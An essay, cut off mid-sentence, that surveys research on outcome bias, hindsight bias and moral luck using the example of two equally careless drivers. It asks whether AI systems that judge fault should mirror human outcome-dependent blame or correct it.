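# Outcome bias and moral luck: should AI judges of fault reproduce human blame patterns or correct them?

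## Two equally careless drivers and the choice an AI judge faces

People usually judge a careless act more harshly when it causes harm than when the same act happens to cause none. Psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, philosophers discuss it as moral luck, and courts face it whenever they decide, after an accident, what someone should have done beforehand. AI systems now draft arbitration awards and tell people who was in the wrong in a dispute, so their designers have to decide whether the systems' verdicts should vary with results as human verdicts do.

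Two drivers, Ruth and Paul, are on the same street on the same afternoon. Each drives at 30 miles an hour and looks down at a phone for four seconds, long enough for the car to cover more than 50 metres. While Ruth is looking down, a child steps out from between two parked cars, and her car hits and badly injures him. No child steps out in front of Paul, who puts the phone away and drives home. Both drivers run the same risk with the same information, since neither can know whether a child is standing behind the parked cars.

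Versions of this story are common in philosophy and law. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) quotes one by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which two drivers, Fate and Fortune, both turn their heads towards a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune completes his journey, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who is left in a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. Keating also cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., meaning one with no accident in the previous five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. This suggests that nearly all carelessness on the road ends without an accident, as Paul's did.

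### Misjudging the risk, and blaming more at the same risk

Suppose some people read only about Ruth, others read only about Paul, and Ruth's readers judge more harshly. This gap is an *outcome effect*, which is any difference in verdict on the same conduct that comes from how things turned out. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, use the term for a similar pair of drivers. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, often prefer it to "bias" because it is neutral.

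An outcome effect is an *outcome bias* only if the outcome should not have counted for the question asked. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, start from the difference between what the person acting knew and what the person judging knows. If Ruth claims that she glanced down for one second, and there is no other record, the collision is some evidence that the glance was longer, since drivers who look away for longer hit more people. Once a phone log and a dashboard camera show that the glance lasted four seconds, the collision adds nothing about its length. Anyone who still rates the quality of Ruth's driving below Paul's is rating her luck. Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants all the relevant information that the decision maker had, including the odds, and treated only the remaining outcome effect as bias.

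*Hindsight bias* is the mistake of seeing an event as having been more probable or foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Baron and Hershey credit the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff with demonstrating it in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked them what odds someone who didn't know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the odds given by people who really didn't know.

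Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of hitting someone during four seconds of inattention on this street is 1 in 5,000, given what a driver can know. A juror who hears about Ruth and pictures the child puts it at 1 in 50. She concludes that Ruth ignored a glaring danger and blames her heavily, which is sensible given her estimate. In the chain Kneer and Skoczeń describe, the result raises the perceived probability, which raises the perceived negligence, which raises the blame. On their account, only the step from result to probability is defective.

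Suppose another juror keeps the odds at 1 in 5,000 for both drivers and agrees that they were equally careless, but blames Ruth more because a child is in hospital. He has no hindsight bias, so a road engineer's testimony about the true odds would not change his mind, though it might well change the first juror's. Whether he has made a mistake depends on whether results may count towards blame, which traffic statistics cannot settle.

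Baron and Hershey described an outcome as affecting an evaluation directly or by changing how probable the outcome seems to have been. Blank and colleagues suspect that both can also happen at once, with the goodness or badness of the result and its apparent foreseeability each affecting the evaluation independently. Either way, a designer who finds an outcome effect in an AI system does not yet know which fault, if any, to repair.

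Accidents are evidence of danger, so the juror who said 1 in 50 may have fairly inferred that the street was riskier than anyone had thought. But Paul drove down the same street, so the higher risk applies to him too. Kneer and Machery also point out in *No luck for moral luck* that criminal law and most of ethics define negligence by the probability at the time of the act. Learning afterwards that a risk was high does not show that a driver should have known it beforehand.

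Unlike outcome effects, outcome bias and hindsight bias, which concern the people judging, *moral luck* concerns Ruth herself. It is the supposed fact that a person's blameworthiness can depend on things outside their control. *Resultant luck* is luck in how one's actions turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) also lists luck in circumstances, character and prior causes, but Ruth and Paul are alike in those respects. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, who opened the modern debate, saw that resultant luck conflicts with what the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle, under which people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control.

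Whether an outcome effect is a bias depends on whether there is resultant moral luck. If there is, the juror who blames Ruth more for the same risk may be right, and then he isn't biased. If there is none, he is biased. The juror who overestimated the odds made a mistake in either case.

### Five verdicts on one event

At least five different verdicts can answer the question "Who was at fault?", and the injury bears on each differently.

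| Verdict | The question about each driver | How the injury could matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongness | Was it wrong to look at the phone? | Only if results can make an act worse |
| Negligence | Did the driver take the care a reasonable person would have taken, given what could be known at the time? | As evidence of what the driver did or could have known, never as part of the standard |
| Blame | How much reproach does the driver deserve? | Disputed: this is the problem of resultant moral luck |
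| Punishment | What penalty, if any, should the driver suffer? | Through blame, or through other aims such as deterrence |
| Compensation | Who should pay for the loss, and how much? | Necessarily: without a loss there is nothing to pay |

Negligence and compensation contrast most sharply, because everything that bears on whether Ruth was negligent had happened by the time her car reached the child, while compensation by definition requires a loss. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, discusses a nearly identical pair of drivers and notes that under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, only the driver who hits a pedestrian is liable, because a claimant must prove actual harm. A court can reach that result without misjudging any probability. Legal vocabulary somewhat obscures the contrast between negligence and compensation, because the tort called "negligence" includes harm as one of its elements. A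 lawyer can therefore truthfully say that Paul has not committed it, although he drove just as negligently as Ruth.

Ruth and Paul ran the same risk, which raises the further question of whether Ruth alone should bear the loss. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, asks whether tort liability can be defended as fair, given that insurance reduces its impact on the people who cause injuries. He points out that compensating victims is central to tort but at best incidental to criminal law. An argument for counting the harm when deciding who pays for a victim's wheelchair therefore does not justify counting it when setting a prison sentence.

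Wrongness and blame are easier to confuse. Two people can agree that both drivers did the same wrong thing and still disagree about how much blame each deserves. Psychologists ask about wrongness and blame separately because people seem to judge them on different grounds. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychological research, describes experiments in which judgments of wrongness depended on what a person believed and wanted, while judgments of blame also depended on what happened. Blame is itself ambiguous, because some philosophers hold that a person can be responsible for more without being more blameworthy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On that view, Ruth is responsible for an injury and Paul is not, but they deserve equal blame.

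There can be reasons to base punishment on outcomes that have little to do with what the person deserves. Baron and Hershey count it as a bias when the outcome changes people's opinion of a decision whose odds they already know, but they think it generally makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are more severe. This is because it is usually hard to establish what the person knew, the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence, and such a rule may set clearer precedents for others. Ordinary people's judgments show a similar split between punishment and blame. *They should have known better* reports two studies about a driver in which the outcome had a substantial effect on how much punishment participants assigned but a relatively slight effect on their judgments of blame and wrongness.

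### Mirroring, correcting, or some of each

An *AI judge of fault* is an AI system that decides, drafts or advises on who was at fault and how seriously. Some draft arbitration awards. For example, the AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes, with a human arbitrator making the final decision. Others assist with insurance claims, and general chatbots answer people who describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame.

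It may be unclear which of the five verdicts these systems are giving. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on personal disputes that people posted online and records verdicts such as "self at fault" and "all at fault". An answer of "self at fault" could mean that the person who posted the dispute acted wrongly, took too little care or deserves reproach.

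Such a system will also usually see only Ruth's file, because nobody brings a claim against Paul. Kneer and Skoczeń observe that in everyday life, too, people mostly assess situations in which a concrete harm has already occurred. Researchers call judging one case alone *separate evaluation*. In *joint evaluation*, the judge sees the harmful and harmless versions side by side. Kneer and Machery found that most people then blame the two agents equally.

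*Mirroring* means designing an AI judge so that its verdicts vary with outcomes as people's verdicts do. The main reasons for it are legitimacy and predictability. Ruth, the child's parents and their lawyers can roughly foresee the system's finding and recognise it as one a human judge might have reached. Developers may also adopt mirroring without noticing. A speaker quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator as "designed to replicate a human judgment". That phrase is not about outcomes in particular, but the AAA-ICDR trained the system on past construction awards, so it could pick up whatever outcome effect the human arbitrators had.

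The main risk of mirroring is that the system copies people's errors along with their values. If human judges overestimate how likely an injury was once they know it happened, a system that copies them faithfully will too, and may find a driver negligent who had taken reasonable care. People also give different verdicts when they see Ruth's case alone than when they see both cases, so there is no single human pattern to copy. Past awards presumably reflect judgments of cases seen alone, since that is how most cases reach an arbitrator.

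*Correcting* means designing an AI judge to give equally careless acts the same verdict, whatever their outcomes. The main reason to do this is fairness. Under the Control Principle, nobody should judge Ruth and Paul differently if the only differences between them are outside their control. One way to correct is *outcome-blind review*, in which the judge works from a record with the result removed. The designer must still decide how severe the shared verdict should be, and could lower Ruth's blame to Paul's level, raise his to hers, or choose a level in between.

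The main risk of withholding the outcome from an AI judge is that it may lose evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, defends the use of outcomes in court because bad results can indicate bad decisions. No evidence is lost in this example, because the four-second glance is a given. In real cases, the glance is often disputed and there is no camera footage, so a system that doesn't know about the collision may accept the driver's account too readily.

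A *mixed policy* corrects some verdicts and lets others vary with the outcome. An AI judge might give Ruth and Paul the same finding on wrongness, negligence and blame, let the punishment depend partly on the injury, and order compensation only where there is a loss. Kneer and Skoczeń divide the verdicts in roughly this way, attributing the outcome effect on negligence and blame to a bias but declining to say the same of punishment. The policy is attractive because each verdict can be based on the reasons that apply to it.

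An AI judge needs information about the child's injuries to set damages, but that information could also raise its estimate of how foreseeable the accident was. In a negligence claim, a driver owes damages only if found careless. An inflated estimate of the risk could therefore make a careful driver pay for the injury, even under a policy that allows the injury to affect only the amount of damages.

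## Experiments on how outcomes change human verdicts

### Rating a decision when the odds are known

In one of the medical cases from Baron and Hershey's experiments, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Twenty undergraduates read both versions, spaced well apart in a list of 15 cases, and rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to evaluate the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by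 an average of 0.70 points.

Someone reading a medical story may suspect that the physician knew more than the text says, so Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in their third experiment, where the gambler could have no extra information. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 40 participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When a man chose the safer option instead, participants thought better of his decision if the riskier one would have lost.

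The fifth experiment set the outcome against the quality of the reasoning. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In two of the four conditions, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, so switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win. Yet when the classmate had won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each of these students saw only one outcome, so they were not prompted to compare outcomes.

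Most of the participants Baron and Hershey asked thought outcomes should not count. In the first experiment, the researchers asked the last eight participants, and seven said the outcome should not have affected their ratings. Those seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four people said they had ignored the outcome, but all four also rated successful decisions higher.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read one version and had to answer questions about the 8% death rate and the result before giving a rating. In half the versions, the patient made the decision himself.

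| Who decided, and what happened | Average rating in 1988 | Average rating in the replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician, operation succeeded | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician, operation failed | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, operation succeeded | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, operation failed | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap in ratings between success and failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The gaps for the same case in the original 1988 study were 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the 1988 participants had seen both endings and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Participants in the replication rated physicians and patients about equally after a success, but rated physicians lower after a failure.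 This difference matters for professional liability, where the person under review has usually decided on someone else's behalf.

In the replication, only 44 participants, about 6%, said that the outcome definitely or probably should not count when evaluating the decision. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant that it definitely should. So most participants were not breaking their own rule by letting the outcome affect their ratings, whereas Baron and Hershey's undergraduates seem to have been. However, participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. Even the 44 who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

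### Professional reviewers and judges

Of the five verdicts, negligence is the closest to a judgment of decision quality, though the two are not the same. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, studied a judgment even closer to negligence. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The cases came from a research collection of closed malpractice claims, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from APSF, an American patient-safety foundation. For each case, Caplan and colleagues wrote a twin identical except for the severity of the injury, changing permanent harm to temporary harm or the reverse. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study.

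Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. Ratings were significantly harsher for the more severe injury in 15 of the 21 pairs. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes this as a roughly 30% greater chance that reviewers would call the care substandard. Caplan and colleagues measured the drop in "appropriate" ratings, which is slightly different because their reviewers could also answer "impossible to judge". Some of the drop may therefore reflect uncertainty instead of criticism.

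The anaesthetists were applying their own profession's standard to realistic files, so this is strong evidence that outcomes influence even expert reviewers. It is weaker evidence that they made a mistake, because a case summary leaves things out, and an anaesthetist might reasonably take permanent damage as a sign that the emergency had lasted longer than the summary conveyed. The experiment also compared severe harm with mild harm, so it can't be used to estimate how differently people judge Ruth, who injured a child, and Paul, who injured nobody.

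Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, compared judgments made before and after an accident. Their participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions to protect a riverside property owner from flooding. One group heard the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and 24% thought the precautions were justified. Another group heard parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. The second group also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. Hindsight may not explain the whole 33-point gap, because a trial also differs from a planning hearing in having an injured party who asks for money. Still, a city that follows the majority view at the hearing can expect to lose the trial if a flood occurs.

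Sitting judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 US federal magistrate judges a description of a lawsuit that had gone to appeal. They told different judges different results of the appeal, then asked each judge which result had been most likely on the facts. The judges tended to pick the result they had been told. They did not assess whether anyone had taken enough care, so the study shows that judges overestimate how predictable a known result was, but not how much this changes their findings of fault.

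### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people reach moral verdicts through two processes. In one, they consider what the person believed and wanted, and in the other, whether the person caused harm. Judgments of wrongness depend on the first process alone, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The two processes conflict when someone causes harm by accident.

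*Moral judgment as information processing* describes one of the stories Cushman used to test this, in which Jenny is welding beside a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied three things independently: whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether it did. The burn had essentially no effect on ratings of wrongness, but it raised ratings of blame. In a further experiment, people blamed an agent more when the agent caused a harm than when somebody else caused the same harm, so blame seems to depend on the agent's part in the harm and not merely on whether it occurred. The review also describes an experiment on how people punished someone for rolling a die that could produce good, bad or neutral results. Punishment rose when the roller had intended a bad result, and rose further when a bad result came up by chance.

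If this account is right, the effect of outcomes on blame is part of how people understand blame. A rival explanation is that people blame the unlucky agent more because they think she was more careless. The first study in *They should have known better* tested these two explanations. It used a story by Martin and Cushman in which a driver, Cynthia, drives through a very large pile of leaves at the side of the road because her younger brother asks her to. She feels two bumps. In one version she has run over some sticks, and in the other she has killed two children who were hiding in the pile. In the original experiment, 94% of participants wanted to punish Cynthia when the children died, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison, while 85% assigned no punishment when there were only sticks.

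The new study varied how careful Cynthia had been as well as what she hit. Some of its 343 participants were told nothing about her care, as in the original, and the others read a version that presented her as not negligent, negligent or reckless. Each participant saw one version and rated punishment, blame and negligence from 0 to 10. The children's deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points on average, but blame by only 0.94 points. The description of Cynthia's care affected blame much more than the outcome did.

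The study also included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through other variables. Once the analysis accounted for participants' ratings of Cynthia's negligence, causal role and intentions, the direct effect of the outcome on blame fell to 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The direct effect on punishment was still 4.54 points. A second study with 341 participants added a question about wrongness, and the answers followed the same pattern as blame. This is a problem for Cushman's account, which groups blame with punishment rather than with wrongness.

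Judgments about punishment followed their own pattern. When Cynthia was negligent or reckless, 4 of 84 participants wanted to jail her for at least a few weeks after she hit only sticks, and 71 of 89 did after the children died. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, conclude from this and two further experiments that people usually punish an accident severely when, and only when, they think the person was negligent and the result was bad. "Only when" is a little too strong for the leaf-pile data. When the story presented Cynthia as not negligent and the children died, 14 of 41 participants still wanted to jail her, though some of them may not have accepted that she had been careful.

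The mediation analysis is less decisive than it looks, because participants already knew what had happened when they rated Cynthia's negligence. According to Alicke's culpable control model, which Nobes and colleagues discuss as a rival to their own view, people first react to the bad result by blaming the person, and then describe her as negligent to justify the blame. Negligence ratings and blame would be correlated in the same way whichever judgment came first, and it is hard to tell which did when participants give both at one sitting.

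### Judging the two cases side by side

Kneer and Machery asked participants to judge wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. When each participant saw only one agent, the outcome affected all four judgments. When participants saw the lucky and unlucky agents together, the large majority judged them alike on wrongness, permissibility and blame. Punishment judgments depended on the outcome more than the other three did.

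The two designs also suggest why outcomes affect judgments. In separate evaluation, participants thought harm was more probable and the agent more negligent when the harm had occurred. This perceived negligence accounted for the outcome effects on blame and wrongness, but only for part of the effect on punishment. In joint evaluation, people can see that both agents ran the same risk, so they have no reason to assign them different probabilities. Kneer and Machery concluded that the philosophical puzzle about moral luck rests on an intuition that most people do not have once they compare the cases.

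That finding is about a majority. A sizeable minority can still judge the unlucky agent more harshly and produce a difference between the averages. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, for example, the 20 participants gave the same rating to both versions in 46.4% of the pairs, a higher rating to the success in 44.3%, and a higher rating to the failure in 9.3%. Ignoring the outcome was the most common response, yet there was a clear outcome effect on average. The matched cases were also far apart in the list, which makes them harder to compare than two cases on one page.

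Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They tried asking people to estimate the probability of harm before telling them what had happened. If outcomes affect judgments by inflating that estimate, recording it first might have helped, but the outcome effects persisted. Showing people the two cases together reduced the effects, except on blame and punishment. This agrees with Kneer and Machery's results on punishment, but not very well with their results on blame. The difference between counting a majority and comparing averages may explain only some of that discrepancy, so it is not settled whether people who see both cases still blame the unlucky agent more.

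*Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (Skoczeń, 2023) gives an intermediate result for abandoned crimes. It starts from the real case of a man named Smith, who stabbed his uncle twice in the chest during a drunken quarrel in Indiana in 1979, then broke down in remorse and drove him to hospital at high speed. The uncle survived. In most American states, someone in Smith's position can ask for a lighter sentence because he prevented the death. If the uncle had died after the same drive to hospital, Smith would have faced punishment for the completed crime.

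In experiments with 479 participants, Skoczeń compared verdicts on offenders who succeed in undoing their crime with verdicts on offenders who try just as hard and fail. When participants judged the two side by side, the effect of the outcome on blame roughly halved, but the effect on punishment persisted. Skoczeń argues that ordinary people see no meaningful difference between the two offenders, so the law should not treat them differently. The results support this claim better for blame than for punishment. The offenders in these experiments also meant to do harm, and people may weigh luck differently after an intended stabbing than after a careless glance at a phone.

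Skoczeń suggests that the legal rule may survive because of how trials work. A jury sees either the lucky offender or the unlucky one, and its instructions do not ask it to imagine the other result. On this view, the law's treatment of luck reflects many verdicts in cases judged separately, not a considered principle.

There is also evidence that some people count outcomes deliberately. Max and Uhl (2023), in *Moral luck in investment contexts*, told 367 Americans about a finance director who buys complex products tied to the price of oil. On a scale from 0 (very moral) to 100 (very immoral), participants rated her conduct 31 on average if she made a profit and 37 if she made a loss. They were also more likely to call the purchase "investing", rather than speculating or gambling, after a profit (45%) than after a loss (33%). In a second study, participants evaluated the decision before learning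 the result and could reconsider afterward. People revised their moral evaluations after a bad result. They had their earlier answers in front of them, so the change was probably deliberate. But the story gave no odds, so a participant could also have treated the loss as evidence of how risky the products had been.

Joint evaluation may not show what people really think, even though it gives them the comparison that the Control Principle is about. A participant who sees two stories that differ in one sentence can guess that the experimenter is testing for consistency, and may give equal ratings for that reason. Baron and Hershey had the opposite worry, that seeing both versions might suggest to participants that the outcome was supposed to matter. It is safest to read separate evaluation as measuring how people judge a single case, and joint evaluation as measuring which judgments they will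 defend when they can compare the two cases.

### Error or reasonable inference

Nearly all of these studies use *vignettes*, short written stories in which the experimenter can change one detail and hold everything else constant. Vignettes work well for showing that an outcome changes a verdict, but much less well for showing why, because readers have to fill in what a few sentences leave out.

Nobes and colleagues base their account on the fact that most of the studies reporting strong outcome effects did not tell participants how careful the agent had been. They argue that people then assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless, and that a worse accident involved more carelessness. The leaf-pile study offers some support for this, since participants who were told nothing about Cynthia's care thought her as negligent as did those whose version presented her as negligent.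 The same reasoning applies to Jenny. Cushman did not tell his participants whether she had taken any precautions, so those who read about the burn could suppose that she should have asked her partner to wear gloves. The burn's seemingly direct effect on blame might then reflect a judgment that she was careless.

If people blame an agent more because they infer carelessness from the accident, they are not obviously being irrational, since an accident is some evidence of carelessness when other facts are missing. Nobes and colleagues contrast this kind of updating with the hindsight explanation that Kneer and Machery and Kneer and Skoczeń prefer. Both sides agree that the outcome affects blame mostly by making the agent seem more negligent, but they disagree about whether people are entitled to draw that conclusion.

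A series of studies using the same story has not settled how much a victim's identity affects blame. In the story, Peter Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and shoots a shadowy figure in his daughter's bedroom. Alicke and Davis found that people rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 if the dead man was a burglar and 5.78 if he was an innocent family friend. Enzle and Hawkins then gave Garmess a baseball bat instead of a gun in some versions, to make him seem less negligent, and the difference disappeared. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis repeated the experiment and still found a difference, though a small one, even when Garmess was unarmed and merely called out. When Nobes and colleagues ran the gun-and-bat version again with 300 participants, the victim's identity and the weapon had only slight effects, while participants' ratings of negligence strongly predicted their judgments of blame, wrongness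 and punishment.

The Garmess story has another problem as a test of luck. Someone dies in every version with a gun or a bat, but the versions differ in whether the dead man was a criminal. A person who blames Garmess less for killing a burglar may think that the burglar brought it on himself, or that Garmess was right about the danger. Neither reason applies in the case of Ruth and Paul.

Experiments that leave little to infer can separate error from inference more directly. The roulette gambles tested judgments of decision quality this way, and the die experiment tested punishment, since the odds of a fair wheel or die do not depend on how careful anyone was. Outcome effects appeared in both, so inference about missing facts cannot be the whole explanation for those two verdicts. The evidence on blame is thinner. The leaf-pile study offers a partial test, because some participants had a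 description of Cynthia's care and others had none. If people were only filling gaps, the outcome should have changed blame more among participants without the description. The analysis found no sign of such a difference, but the outcome had so little effect on blame in any version that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Participants may disbelieve even an explicit vignette. Baron and Hershey acknowledged that some of their participants may have doubted what they read about the decision maker's knowledge. They would still call the result a bias if the participants had no good reason for the doubt. That seems right for a roulette wheel but less clearly right for Cynthia, because a reader who learns that two children died under a car may sensibly wonder whether the driver was as careful as described.

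The size of the effects also depends heavily on the story. Punishment differed by more than half the length of the scale between two dead children and a few broken sticks, but that is an extreme contrast. Across many studies, the link is usually much weaker. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt in which the average correlation between outcome severity and blame was 0.17, equivalent to about 3% of the variation in blame. The replication of the bypass case used a single scenario, as Aiyer and colleagues note, so its large effect may not carry over to other decisions. The punishments in these studies were also hypothetical, so the sentences people chose on a ten-point scale may be poor guides to what they would impose on a real driver.

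Whether outcome effects are errors or reasonable inferences affects what an AI judge should learn from human verdicts. A survey participant who reads five sentences about a driver may reasonably suspect carelessness after a crash. An AI judge with a full record of the driving has far less reason to suspect it and should not copy the participant's verdict. Even a complete record would not remove the effect of outcomes on punishment, since many people still punish an unlucky agent more than a lucky one when they can see that both did the same thing.

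## Philosophical arguments about whether results can change blame

### The clash between control and ordinary blame

Experiments can show how much more people blame Ruth than Paul, but not whether she deserves the extra blame. Most philosophers approach that question through the Control Principle, which limits moral assessment to what a person controls. Its corollary is that two people who differ only in things beyond their control deserve the same assessment. Both seem right in easy cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her when you learn that somebody pushed her. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs out in front of one of them, we are reluctant to blame the driver who killed the dog more than the other.

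The principle comes into conflict with ordinary blame in four steps:

1. Ruth and Paul made the same choice with the same information, and ran the same risk.
2. They differ only in that a child stepped out in front of Ruth, which neither of them controlled.
3. By the corollary, they deserve the same blame.
4. Yet people ordinarily blame a driver in Ruth's position more, and think that she deserves it.

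Steps 1 and 2 are built into the story, but a philosopher can still reject the corollary, reject the extra blame as a mistake, or argue that the harsher reaction to Ruth is not really a judgment about what she deserves.

Adam Smith described the conflict in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), and Lang (2018) credits him in *Gauguin's lucky escape* with anticipating the modern problem. Smith held that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention behind an action. He thought everyone agrees in the abstract that their feelings should follow this rule, but that in particular cases the actual consequences of an action "have a very great effect upon our sentiments concerning its merit or demerit". He doubted that anyone's feelings follow the rule entirely.

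The current debate began with a 1976 symposium between Williams and Nagel. *Moral Luck* (1979), the later version of Nagel's paper, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs out and the bad brakes contribute to her death, he will blame himself for the death, but if nothing happens, he has only slight negligence to blame himself for. Nagel thinks this is a genuine moral judgment and not a passing emotion, because people can make it in advance. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. This example is a problem for the view that moral luck comes from hindsight, because a result that nobody knows yet cannot distort anyone's view of the odds.

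Nagel thought the Control Principle was part of ordinary moral thinking, since blame seems to weaken whenever we notice that something was outside a person's control, and he did not conclude that the principle is false. But nobody fully controls their temperament, the situations they face or the causes of their choices. If we subtract all of that, the part of a person we can fairly judge shrinks, in his phrase, "to an extensionless point". He believed the problem has, in a sense, no solution. So anyone who uses the principle to argue that Ruth and Paul deserve equal blame has to explain why it applies only to results and doesn't also excuse both of them for being the sort of people who look at phones.

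### Denying that results change what a person deserves

Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). In his view, Ruth is responsible for a glance and an injury, and Paul only for a glance, but they are equally blameworthy. This allows for the feeling that the drivers differ morally in some way, without implying that Ruth is worse.

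Zimmerman's distinction survives the objection that being responsible for more usually makes a person more blameworthy. Someone who steals two bicycles is worse than someone who steals one, but the second theft took a second choice. Ruth and Paul each made one choice, and the extra thing Ruth is responsible for came from the child's movements. The distinction is useful to a tribunal because scope is what matters when deciding who should compensate the child.

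Zimmerman's view is harder to accept when he applies the Control Principle to other kinds of luck. Suppose George kills Henry over an insult. Georg does not kill Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that if Georg would freely have killed Henrik had he heard them, he is just as responsible as George. Countless people would then be blameworthy for things they never did. Hanna replies with the example of a woman raised in a peaceful utopia who would have collaborated with a Nazi-like regime if she had lived under one. He finds her less culpable than a real collaborator, and most readers will probably agree. One can accept Zimmerman's distinction only for results, but then one needs a reason not to extend it to other kinds of luck.

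Richards explains the extra blame differently, arguing that luck changes our evidence about people but never what they deserve. On his view, an assassin who succeeds was probably more committed to the plan than one who fails, and a driver who hits someone was probably less attentive than one who doesn't. If so, the difference in blame should disappear once a phone log and a camera have shown how long each driver looked away. Adler and Schinkel, both discussed in Levy's *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* (2015), object that the difference remains however completely we fill in the facts. Domsky adds that people are also inclined to blame themselves more when their own actions turn out badly, even though they don't need to infer what they were thinking.

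Richards also holds that we should judge a person's character, which actions merely reveal. If so, two drivers with identical characters must be equally blameworthy. Hartman rejects this solution in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*. Judging character would also suit an arbitrator badly. If a usually careful driver and a habitual texter each look down for the same four seconds, the arbitrator should rule on those four seconds without judging the rest of their lives.

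Two recent arguments reach the same conclusion as Richards and Zimmerman without relying on intuitions about drivers. In the first, David Enoch imagines a basketball coach who must choose which player takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether her choice is rational depends on what she knew about the players, so a foolish choice is still foolish if the shot goes in. If we can assess rationality without regard to luck, we can assess morality that way too. Enoch thinks we have reason to do so, because the quality of a choice predicts someone's future conduct better than one result does.

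Matt Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version of the case, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before we can know how blameworthy the assassins are. He infers that if the size of a causal contribution makes no difference to blame, the result makes no difference either. A defender of moral luck could perhaps answer that blame depends on whether a person caused a harm and not on how much they contributed to it, although it would be odd for the first to matter and the second not to matter at all.

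The argument from hindsight bias is an objection to the evidence for moral luck. If people blame Ruth more only because hindsight makes her seem more negligent than Paul, they are reacting to a difference in care that doesn't exist, and their reaction doesn't support the idea that results themselves matter. This is a good argument, but it removes a reason for believing in moral luck without showing that the belief is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a psychological explanation of our intuitions doesn't settle the normative question. Hindsight also doesn't obviously explain Nagel's example of the running bath, where the person makes the judgment before learning the result. A defender of the argument could reply that vividly imagining a drowned baby makes a drowning seem more likely, much as learning of one does.

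### Levy's dissolution of the puzzle

Levy aims to explain why the conflict persists even when all the facts are in, and then to show which side of it to trust. He thinks that people implicitly accept three claims which cannot all be true:

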